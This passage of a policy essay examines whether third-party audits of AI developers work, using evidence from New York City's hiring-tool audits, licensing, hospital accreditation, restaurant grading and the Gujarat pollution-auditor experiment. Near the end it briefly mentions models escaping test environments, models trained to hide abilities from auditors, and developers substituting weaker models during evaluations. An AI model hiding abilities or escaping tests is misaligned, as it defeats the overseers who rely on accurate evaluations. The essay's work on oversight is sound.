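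The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. In 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that other employers had also avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require audits of them.

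### Why the published audits may be the flattering ones

Employers have good reason to hide a poor audit result. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could give a federal agency or a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination case, while withholding it risks a city fine only if the city finds out. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the audit law is the safer choice.

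Selective publication could badly mislead readers. Suppose 100 employers have audits, half of which include an impact ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish their audits and only five with bad results do, 80% of the published audits will show good results.

There is some direct evidence that companies withhold audit results. In interviews for a companion study, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. People in the audit industry also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the rule's threshold. They also found that one employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

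The published results look less favorable in a larger study. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or types of job. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier study, and the low ones were spread randomly across audits, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

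Many employers are evidently willing to publish imperfect results, which suggests that they don't hide every bad audit, but they could still be hiding the worst ones. Nobody can measure how much they are hiding, if anything, without seeing the unpublished audits.

### What the audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them used applicant-tracking software. This software often includes automated screening, but the law would not cover all of it.

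Employers did not reliably repeat the audits. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors posted the new report over the old one at the same web address, so readers who had not saved the old version could not compare the two.

**Missing applicants.** In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The auditor must state how many such people there were but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants have no recorded race, and the tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, the group's true selection rate lies between

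s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

The city's worked example has 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme. Under them, 70% of the published ratios for which they could do the calculation might really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

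An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, partly because one or two decisions can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But they are less than 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could lawfully omit the only low ratio.

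**Pooled data.** Employers that use the same software can pool their data, so an audit may contain little or nothing from the employer that publishes it. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Pooling different jobs can also hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 60% of women and 40% of men for office jobs, and the reverse for engineering jobs. If both types of job draw the same number of applicants, half of them women, the pooled impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, although it is 0.67 within each type. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of tools that passed bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

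**Artificial data.** If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits used randomly generated scores, and others had the same selection rate for every group. Neither kind of audit seems to reveal anything about how the tool treats real applicants.

One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

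### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the audits published by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors called the city's enforcement system "ineffective".

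If all 17 were real violations, the city had missed at least 16 of them in documents it was already examining. It had also started with the easiest cases, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore could not detect an employer that used hiring software but published no audit.

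In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and the way companies published the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' study and so has a commercial interest in the law. By their account, the city had a formal procedure for investigations and access to technical experts in another department, but made little use of either.

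Complaints were not an effective substitute for inspections. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the city received very few complaints during the two years and did not check whether its complaint system was working. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

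Even a perfect hotline might not have received many complaints, because a rejected applicant would have to know that software had screened the application, that the employer had given the software's output enough weight for the law to apply, and that no valid audit existed.

Wright and colleagues thought the city had no power to go looking for violations, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows the city to do this and that it rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, since the city reviewed the 32 companies without needing a complaint.

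The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because the department had rarely looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

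The department has since become much more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). In September 2026, it created a 36-person division of data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The department has also warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms, but it does not seem to have publicized a fine under Local Law 144.

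### How far the comparison goes

Some of New York City's problems are much easier to avoid when auditing frontier AI developers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while thousands of employers in the city might use hiring software. OpenAI, Anthropic and their products are well known, so a missing audit report under the Illinois law will be easy to notice. Illinois officials will also receive a redacted copy of each report, whereas New York City doesn't collect its audit reports centrally.

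Developers will still have some of the discretion that employers have in New York, because they will write the framework they are audited against and choose which passages to redact. They could then withhold parts of a report, but not the whole report. A voluntary scheme like California's is more likely to leave whole reports unpublished.

A frontier developer also has better access to the evidence. Employers in New York usually lease their software, so they and their auditors may be unable to examine the vendor's code or training data. OpenAI has the code and training data for its own models and can show them to an auditor if it chooses or the law requires it.

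Complaints could also work better for frontier AI if they come from employees. Members of the public are as unlikely as job applicants to know whether a company skipped a test, but an engineer who worked on the model might well know. A regulator that wanted such complaints would have to protect the people who make them and have staff available to take them.

New York's auditors had to divide one percentage by another, and they had a worked example to follow. Even so, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This seems to have happened mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include. A safety audit of a frontier developer is broader and leaves far more room for disagreement, because the auditor will have to judge whether the company assessed a catastrophic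 risk properly. If a regulator misses a faulty audit of that kind, a second reviewer may struggle to prove that it was faulty.

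## Whether licences and certificates track quality

An audit can be free of mistakes and still give outsiders no useful information. A certificate helps someone choose between companies only if certified companies are safer than the rest. For a legislator to have good reason to make certification compulsory, getting certified must also make companies safer.

### Selection and treatment

Good companies may be more likely to seek a certificate (selection), and certification may also improve companies (a treatment effect). Either would make certified companies look better than uncertified ones, so simply comparing the two groups cannot distinguish selection from a treatment effect.

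Suppose 70% of developers are safe. A voluntary certificate attracts 80% of the safe ones but only 20% of the unsafe ones, because unsafe developers would rather avoid the questions. Even if the auditor passes every applicant, about 90% of the certified developers will be safe. Now suppose the state makes certification compulsory. If every developer applies and the auditor still passes them all, only 70% of certified developers will be safe, the same share as before anyone was certified.

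A voluntary scheme like California's could therefore produce impressive figures that are a poor guide to the results of a compulsory one like Illinois's. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a developer that expects lawsuits might want an audit to cite in court.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) examined ISO 9001, an international standard for how companies manage quality. Using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, it compared those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Their injury rates also fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

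Matching removes only differences recorded in the data, and managers' plans usually aren't recorded. A company that expects to grow may get certified because a large customer insists on it. The certificate might also bring in new customers, which would be a real effect of certification but not an improvement in quality. The result on injuries is the most relevant to safety and the least impressive, which isn't surprising because ISO 9001 is not a standard for preventing injuries.

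### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends heavily on how often unsafe companies pass. Suppose again that 70% of companies are safe, and that safe companies pass an audit 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 companies, 665 of the 700 safe ones pass. If unsafe companies pass 60% of the time, 180 of the 300 unsafe ones also pass, and 79% of the companies that passed are safe. If unsafe companies pass only 10% of the time, 30 of them pass, and 96% of the companies that passed are safe.

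This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(safe given a pass) = P(pass given safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(pass)

| How often unsafe companies pass | Chance that a company is safe after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 10% | 96% | 11% |

In the first row, the audit result gives no information about safety, because safe and unsafe companies pass equally often. In the second, a fail is much more informative than a pass. But outsiders may never hear about the fails, as New York City's experience with unpublished bias audits suggests.

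A pass would remain strong evidence of safety even if auditors failed more safe companies. If safe companies passed only 80% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, a pass would still raise confidence that a company is safe to 95%. An auditor who wants passes to be meaningful should worry more about passing unsafe companies, whether because the check is shallow, the company hides evidence or the auditor wants to keep a client.

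Confidence in a certified company also depends on what share of companies are safe to begin with. If only 30% were safe, passing the strict audit in the last row would raise confidence that a company is safe to 80% instead of 96%. Nobody knows what share of frontier developers are safe, so people with different estimates will reasonably draw different conclusions from the same certificate.

### Licences for tradespeople and rules for child care

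Many occupational licences are mainly entry requirements. An electrician passes an exam, pays a fee and can then work for years without anyone inspecting their work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examines the effects of such licences on an American website where people request quotes for home repairs.

The study first tested whether customers care about licences. A tradesperson could upload a licence to the site, which typically took about six days to verify it and display a badge. The badge did not significantly change tradespeople's chances of winning work, whereas a first review raised the chance of winning a job by 2.8 percentage points. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Perhaps customers didn't care about licences,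 or perhaps they assumed that everyone had one.

The researchers then tested whether stricter licensing improved the work. They scored the strictness of each state's rules for each occupation, using requirements such as fees, exams and experience. Pest controllers in Oregon, where the rules were about average, had to be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Plumbers in Rhode Island, where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, had to be 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years' experience.

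An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices. For jobs with a predicted price above $1,000, prices were 21.4% higher. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the site again. The estimate for reviews is fairly precise, so an improvement of much more than one percentage point is unlikely.

This is good evidence that tightening licence requirements can raise prices without making customers more satisfied. It is weaker evidence against having licences at all, because Farronato and colleagues compared strict rules with lenient ones and left out occupations in states that did not regulate them. The ratings were also bunched near the top (the median quote came from someone averaging 4.9 stars), so they may not have distinguished good work from excellent work.

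Blair and Fisher, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023), summarize three earlier studies of online platforms, which found that licensing came with higher prices but no improvement in customers' reports of quality or in the platforms' own measures of safety. Farronato and colleagues cite older studies of electricians, dentists, accountants and doctors in which stricter licensing had no effect on quality or made it worse. Teachers were an exception, but the benefits went mainly to high-income areas.

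The effects of regulating child care also differed by local income. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed individual child-care centres and local markets over time, which let them control for lasting differences between states. Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in richer ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Hotz and Xiao (2006) found that requiring more staff per child deterred new centres from opening.

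That earlier version used accreditation records from a national association for the education of young children. If accreditation was the measure of quality, the research partly measures one credential by another. Average quality can also rise only because the worst centres close. Children who then find a place in a better centre benefit, but an average across the surviving centres leaves out the children who don't find one.

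A licence for AI developers could likewise raise average quality by keeping out the worst developers. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator might hesitate to close one. If it never refuses or withdraws a licence, any benefit has to come from developers improving to meet the conditions.

### Entry requirements and continuing checks

An exam may be a reasonable test of a plumber because the skills last, but a frontier developer's safety depends on models that it replaces every few months. Suppose a strict audit leaves an outsider 96% confident that a developer is safe, and each major release has a one-in-ten chance of making a safe developer unsafe. If nobody fixes the problems, confidence falls to about 70% after three releases, which is where it stood before the audit in the earlier example.

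Continuing inspection can correct for this only if inspectors recheck whatever has changed. California's planned register of AI auditors is closer to the plumber's licence, so an auditor who qualifies in 2027 could know little about the models of 2030.

### Accredited hospitals

Hospitals are a better test than plumbing because inspectors return and researchers can count deaths. In the United States, a private accreditor inspects most hospitals, while state officials review the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by states.

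A comparison of accredited hospitals with other hospitals covered more than 4.2 million Medicare patients over 65. Crist reported for Reuters Health that death rates did not differ. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports that accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer patients within 30 days. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, did no better than those accredited by its smaller competitors.

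Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, noted that large and wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expect them to get better results. That should have made accreditation look good here. "We've put a lot of faith and resources into accreditation," Jha said in comments reprinted by Advisory Board (2018).

However, every hospital in the study had some kind of inspection, so the comparison cannot show whether state officials were as effective as private accreditors or whether both were ineffective. It gives no reason to think that a private auditor would protect the public better than a government inspector.

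Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that accreditation will not improve every aspect of quality, so researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is fair for a hospital standard that covers, say, record-keeping. But patients probably assume they are less likely to die in an accredited hospital, and the study tested that belief. The small fall in deaths during surprise inspections is compatible with the study's result, since a brief improvement would barely affect a hospital's average over several years.

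Other studies are more favourable. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covered 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit, and none concluded that accreditation did overall harm. But several of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with an accreditor's standards, and found that patients were less likely to die at the more compliant ones.

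Those studies address a different question from Lam and colleagues'. They suggest that an inspector's detailed findings can be informative even when the certificate isn't, because a hospital that barely passes gets the same certificate as an excellent one. Well-run hospitals may simply be good at both medicine and compliance, but patients could still use the findings to choose a hospital. In Illinois, the list of a developer's "material deviations" may similarly be more useful than the auditor's verdict that the developer "substantially complied".

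The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV, on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. At the usual 5% threshold, 24 tests would produce about one such result by chance.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

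In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and having them display the result on a card. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that, after this change, hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. They also found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene.

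The study became a popular example of how a simple public grade can improve safety. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, note that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading. Officials or commentators cited the food-poisoning result in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

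Ho and colleagues wanted to run a randomized trial of grading in Seattle. When they planned it, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They wondered why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, and obtained hospital records for 1983 to 2009 instead of only 1995 to 1999. They also collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more common than admissions. Los Angeles had about 1,701 confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s but only 213 admissions.

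The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California in the years before grading began. Cases were already falling by 1998, and they also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, graded from January 1998 | 20.0 | 16.1 | −3.9 |
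| Orange County, not graded | 20.3 | 12.0 | −8.3 |

The usual way to estimate the effect of a policy like grading is to subtract the change in a place without it from the change in the place that adopted it. Here that gives −3.9 − (−8.3) = +4.4, so cases fell less in Los Angeles than in the neighbouring county. Data from two counties in one year are not enough to show that grading caused harm, but cases could evidently fall steeply without it.

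Ho and colleagues also ran placebo tests, applying the original method to other Southern Californian counties as if they had introduced grading in 1998, though none had. The method found effects about as large as those in Los Angeles. The original study had used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, and its model assumed that those disorders and food poisoning followed the same trend in the rest of California. Once Ho and colleagues allowed the trends to differ and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the benefit of grading disappeared.

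In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison seems much fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak, so Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument.

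Their result does not prove that grades are useless. In a summary of the research, Ho and colleagues say that a small number of outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions. In a short study, the end of an outbreak can therefore easily look like a policy's success, while the sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the earlier findings about inspection scores and customers.

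Higher scores are hard to interpret, though, because they could reflect cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. It also cites Daniel Ho's research, which found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Diners learn less from an A when more dirty kitchens get one, just as an audit pass is less informative when more unsafe AI companies get one.

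### Why ordinary quality says little about disasters

A customer can rate a roofer's manners and price straight away but may not learn for years that the roofer ignored basic safety. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures probably miss such problems, along with harm to other people and very rare but serious mistakes. Missing these problems is tolerable in a study of house painting, but they are most of what an audit of a frontier AI developer is supposed to prevent.

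Users might even rate less safe AI models higher. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous experiment will be happier with a model that answers than with one that refuses, and the people the experiment puts at risk don't rate the model. Ordinary measures, such as factual accuracy, could improve every year while the developer got worse at protecting the model from theft.

Disasters can also start outside what the certificate covers. The main cause of the Californian outbreak appears to have been a single large egg farm, so a restaurant could have kept a spotless kitchen and still served contaminated eggs. Similarly, an audit of how a developer tests its models could miss a weakness in a supplier's software.

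Disasters themselves are too rare to settle the matter. If no catastrophe occurs in n years of operation, the highest annual risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ n

If five certified developers operated for ten years without a catastrophe, those 50 developer-years would still be compatible with an annual risk of up to 6% for each developer. Showing that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with five developers.

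Comparing certified and uncertified developers would be harder still. A standard statistical test would need about 4,700 developer-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that certification halves an annual risk of 1%. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, which it won't if the models keep changing.

### Data that could validate an AI certificate

Without catastrophes to count, researchers will have to rely on near misses. Besides escapes from test environments, these might include thefts or attempted thefts of model files, safeguards that outsiders defeat, and dangerous abilities that a developer discovers only after release. Researchers would then check whether developers with better audit results had fewer near misses.

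For that comparison to be fair, every developer, certified or not, would have to report such events under the same definitions. Otherwise, an honest developer with good monitoring would look worse than one that never checked. The reports would also need denominators, such as the number of test runs, because ten escapes in a million runs may be less worrying than two in a thousand.

Someone would then have to match each developer's incidents to its earlier audit results, including failures and detailed findings. Illinois officials might be able to try this, because the state will receive incident reports and redacted audit reports. Outside researchers could not, because the published incident reports will not name developers. Even the officials will not see the many near misses that developers do not have to report.

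Even a perfect match between certification and quality would not show whether audits improve developers or better developers are more likely to get certified. There are too few developers to randomize who gets an audit, but an auditor could choose at random which projects or model releases within a company to examine in depth. If the examined projects later had fewer problems than the others, the audit would be a likely reason. Staff might apply the lessons to other projects, and the comparison would then understate the benefit.

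Regulators could also measure how often auditors miss problems by planting some. With a developer's cooperation, they could forge a test record, switch off a monitoring system, or include a model trained to hide an ability, and see what the auditor found. An auditor who found 12 of 20 planted problems would have an estimated detection rate of 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and real problems may be harder to find than planted ones. The result would still give a rough estimate of how often an unsafe developer would pass, which is the number that matters most in the Bayes calculation.

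## Whether auditors report truthfully on the firms that pay them

An auditor who finds a problem still has to report it, and doing so may anger the company that pays the fee. AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, as is normal practice. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could not name any audit market that worked differently.

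### How the fee can bias the report

A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. Auditors know that a reputation for leniency can bring in work, even if no client asks for a false report. Once hired, an auditor usually hopes for next year's contract. It may also sell the client consulting, which a critical report would put at risk.

The company can also negotiate the scope of the audit. An auditor who agrees not to examine models used only internally can write a truthful report that leaves out the worst problem. Such an omission is harder to police than a lie because the report contains no false statement.

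An auditor who cares only about money will soften a bad finding if

q × V > d × L

where q is the chance that a frank report loses the client, V is the profit expected from that client's future work, d is the chance that somebody exposes the softened report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose a frank report has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $3 million, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, softening the report saves $1.5 million on average and risks only $500,000. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss rises to $2 million, and honesty pays.

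Most proposed remedies change one of these four numbers. If an outside body assigns the auditors, q falls. Limits on consulting reduce V, checks on auditors' work raise d, and the threat of losing a licence raises L.

Auditors can also be biased without knowing it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Punishment would have less effect on an auditor who sincerely believes the report is fair.

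### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

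Judging by the prices, many auditors did not seem to be doing proper audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants under reformed rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The reforms had four parts:

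- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

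To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the errors for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the usual rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

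| | Usual rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors seem to have invented many of the readings. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, probably because writing down a reading just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement, even at plants that were well under it.

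The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. A government that wants truthful AI audits should therefore worry at least as much about the terms on which auditors work as about their character.

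About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed rules were also polluting less than plants under the usual rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the second group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Still, more truthful audits seem to have reduced pollution more than the extra inspections the same regulator was testing at the time.

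Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Plants evidently cleaned up when an honest report could bring a severe penalty. In Illinois, a bad audit finding carries no penalty by itself, so honest audits might change developers' behaviour less.

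The experiment cannot show which reform caused the improvement, because the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. There were too few plants to test each reform separately. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors report more truthfully. Auditors under the usual rules also reported more accurately if they had recently had a back-check. But the researchers did not randomize either comparison.

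The reforms probably depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and lenient auditors would still attract clients if firms chose their own. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of taking measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, recommended that the regulator adopt assignment, back-checks and fixed payments together.

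The researchers tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

### Repeat visits and competition for clients

Who pays the auditor also seems to matter in factories that supply international brands, though less than in Gujarat. Short, Toffel and Hugill's *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

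The effect may be smaller because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but cannot choose the auditor has less power over the result. The auditing company assigned its staff by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors were given the better factories. Nobody back-checked these audits, so there is no way to tell how many violations every team missed.

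The number of violations recorded also varied with the make-up of the audit team. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams recorded 6% more violations and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors who had taken seven more of the company's training courses recorded about one extra violation per audit, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Training in how to audit may likewise matter more than a graduate degree for AI auditors.

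Competition between auditors can make them more lenient. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional rival, up to about the sixth, increased the pass rate.

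Because the price of a test was fixed, garages could not compete for these customers by charging less, but they could pass dirty cars to keep the owners' repair business, which was worth far more than the test. Bennett and colleagues found that competition had the strongest effect on the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, for instance by testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. This suggests that differences between neighbourhoods explain at most part of the differences in pass rates. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which is unlikely to be explained by owners having already repaired their engines.

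New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition, presumably because they had few customers and needed more. That is a bad sign for Illinois, where compulsory audits starting in 2028 will suddenly create demand for auditors. Many auditing firms will be new to this work and eager for a famous first client. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, which would relieve the shortage of expertise but could also give developers more chances to find a lenient auditor.

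Having fewer auditors does not guarantee honesty either. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect its reputation, but they suggest, based on recent American history, that this is not enough without oversight. Credit ratings are a plausible example, since a few large agencies dominated that market before the 2008 crash.

### A board that inspects the auditors

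The United States tried to fix financial auditing mainly by supervising the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, a private nonprofit, decides who may audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and investigates failures. It can fine an auditor or revoke its registration.

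The Act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Together, these reforms made misreporting more likely to be exposed and more damaging to the auditor if it was, and they reduced the income at stake with each client. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the proposal failed.

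It is hard to tell how much the PCAOB has improved American audits, because Congress changed several rules at once and did not keep a randomly chosen group of companies under the old ones for comparison. Outsiders also can't check a financial audit as they can a pollution audit, by taking their own reading at every company ten days later. If scandals became rarer, the PCAOB, the limits on consulting or luck could be responsible. Duflo and colleagues, writing 11 years after the Act, did not think that it or any other reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

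Evidence from Gujarat offers some indirect support for the PCAOB's approach, because auditors there seemed to become more accurate after a back-check. It also shows that formal powers can achieve little when nobody uses them, since auditors misreported before the experiment even though the regulator could already decertify them for dishonesty.

A smaller measure is to require the lead auditor to sign the report personally. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this improved results in financial auditing. They suggest it for AI partly because a respectable lead auditor could otherwise serve as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest.

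### How AI evaluators depend on developers

Philanthropists and AI companies fund most outside assessments of AI models. Refusing the companies' money removes only part of the conflict of interest, because evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies but could not do its assessments without the access they provide.

An evaluator whose reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models may value access more than any fee. V in the formula then includes future access as well as future profit. The Gujarat auditors had no comparable reason to please a plant's owner, because textile factories' chimneys are much alike.

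Developers also control the conditions of access. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have faced very low limits on how often they could query a model, updates during a test, and weaker versions of a model that the company substituted without notice when its systems were busy. Many of these problems are probably accidental.

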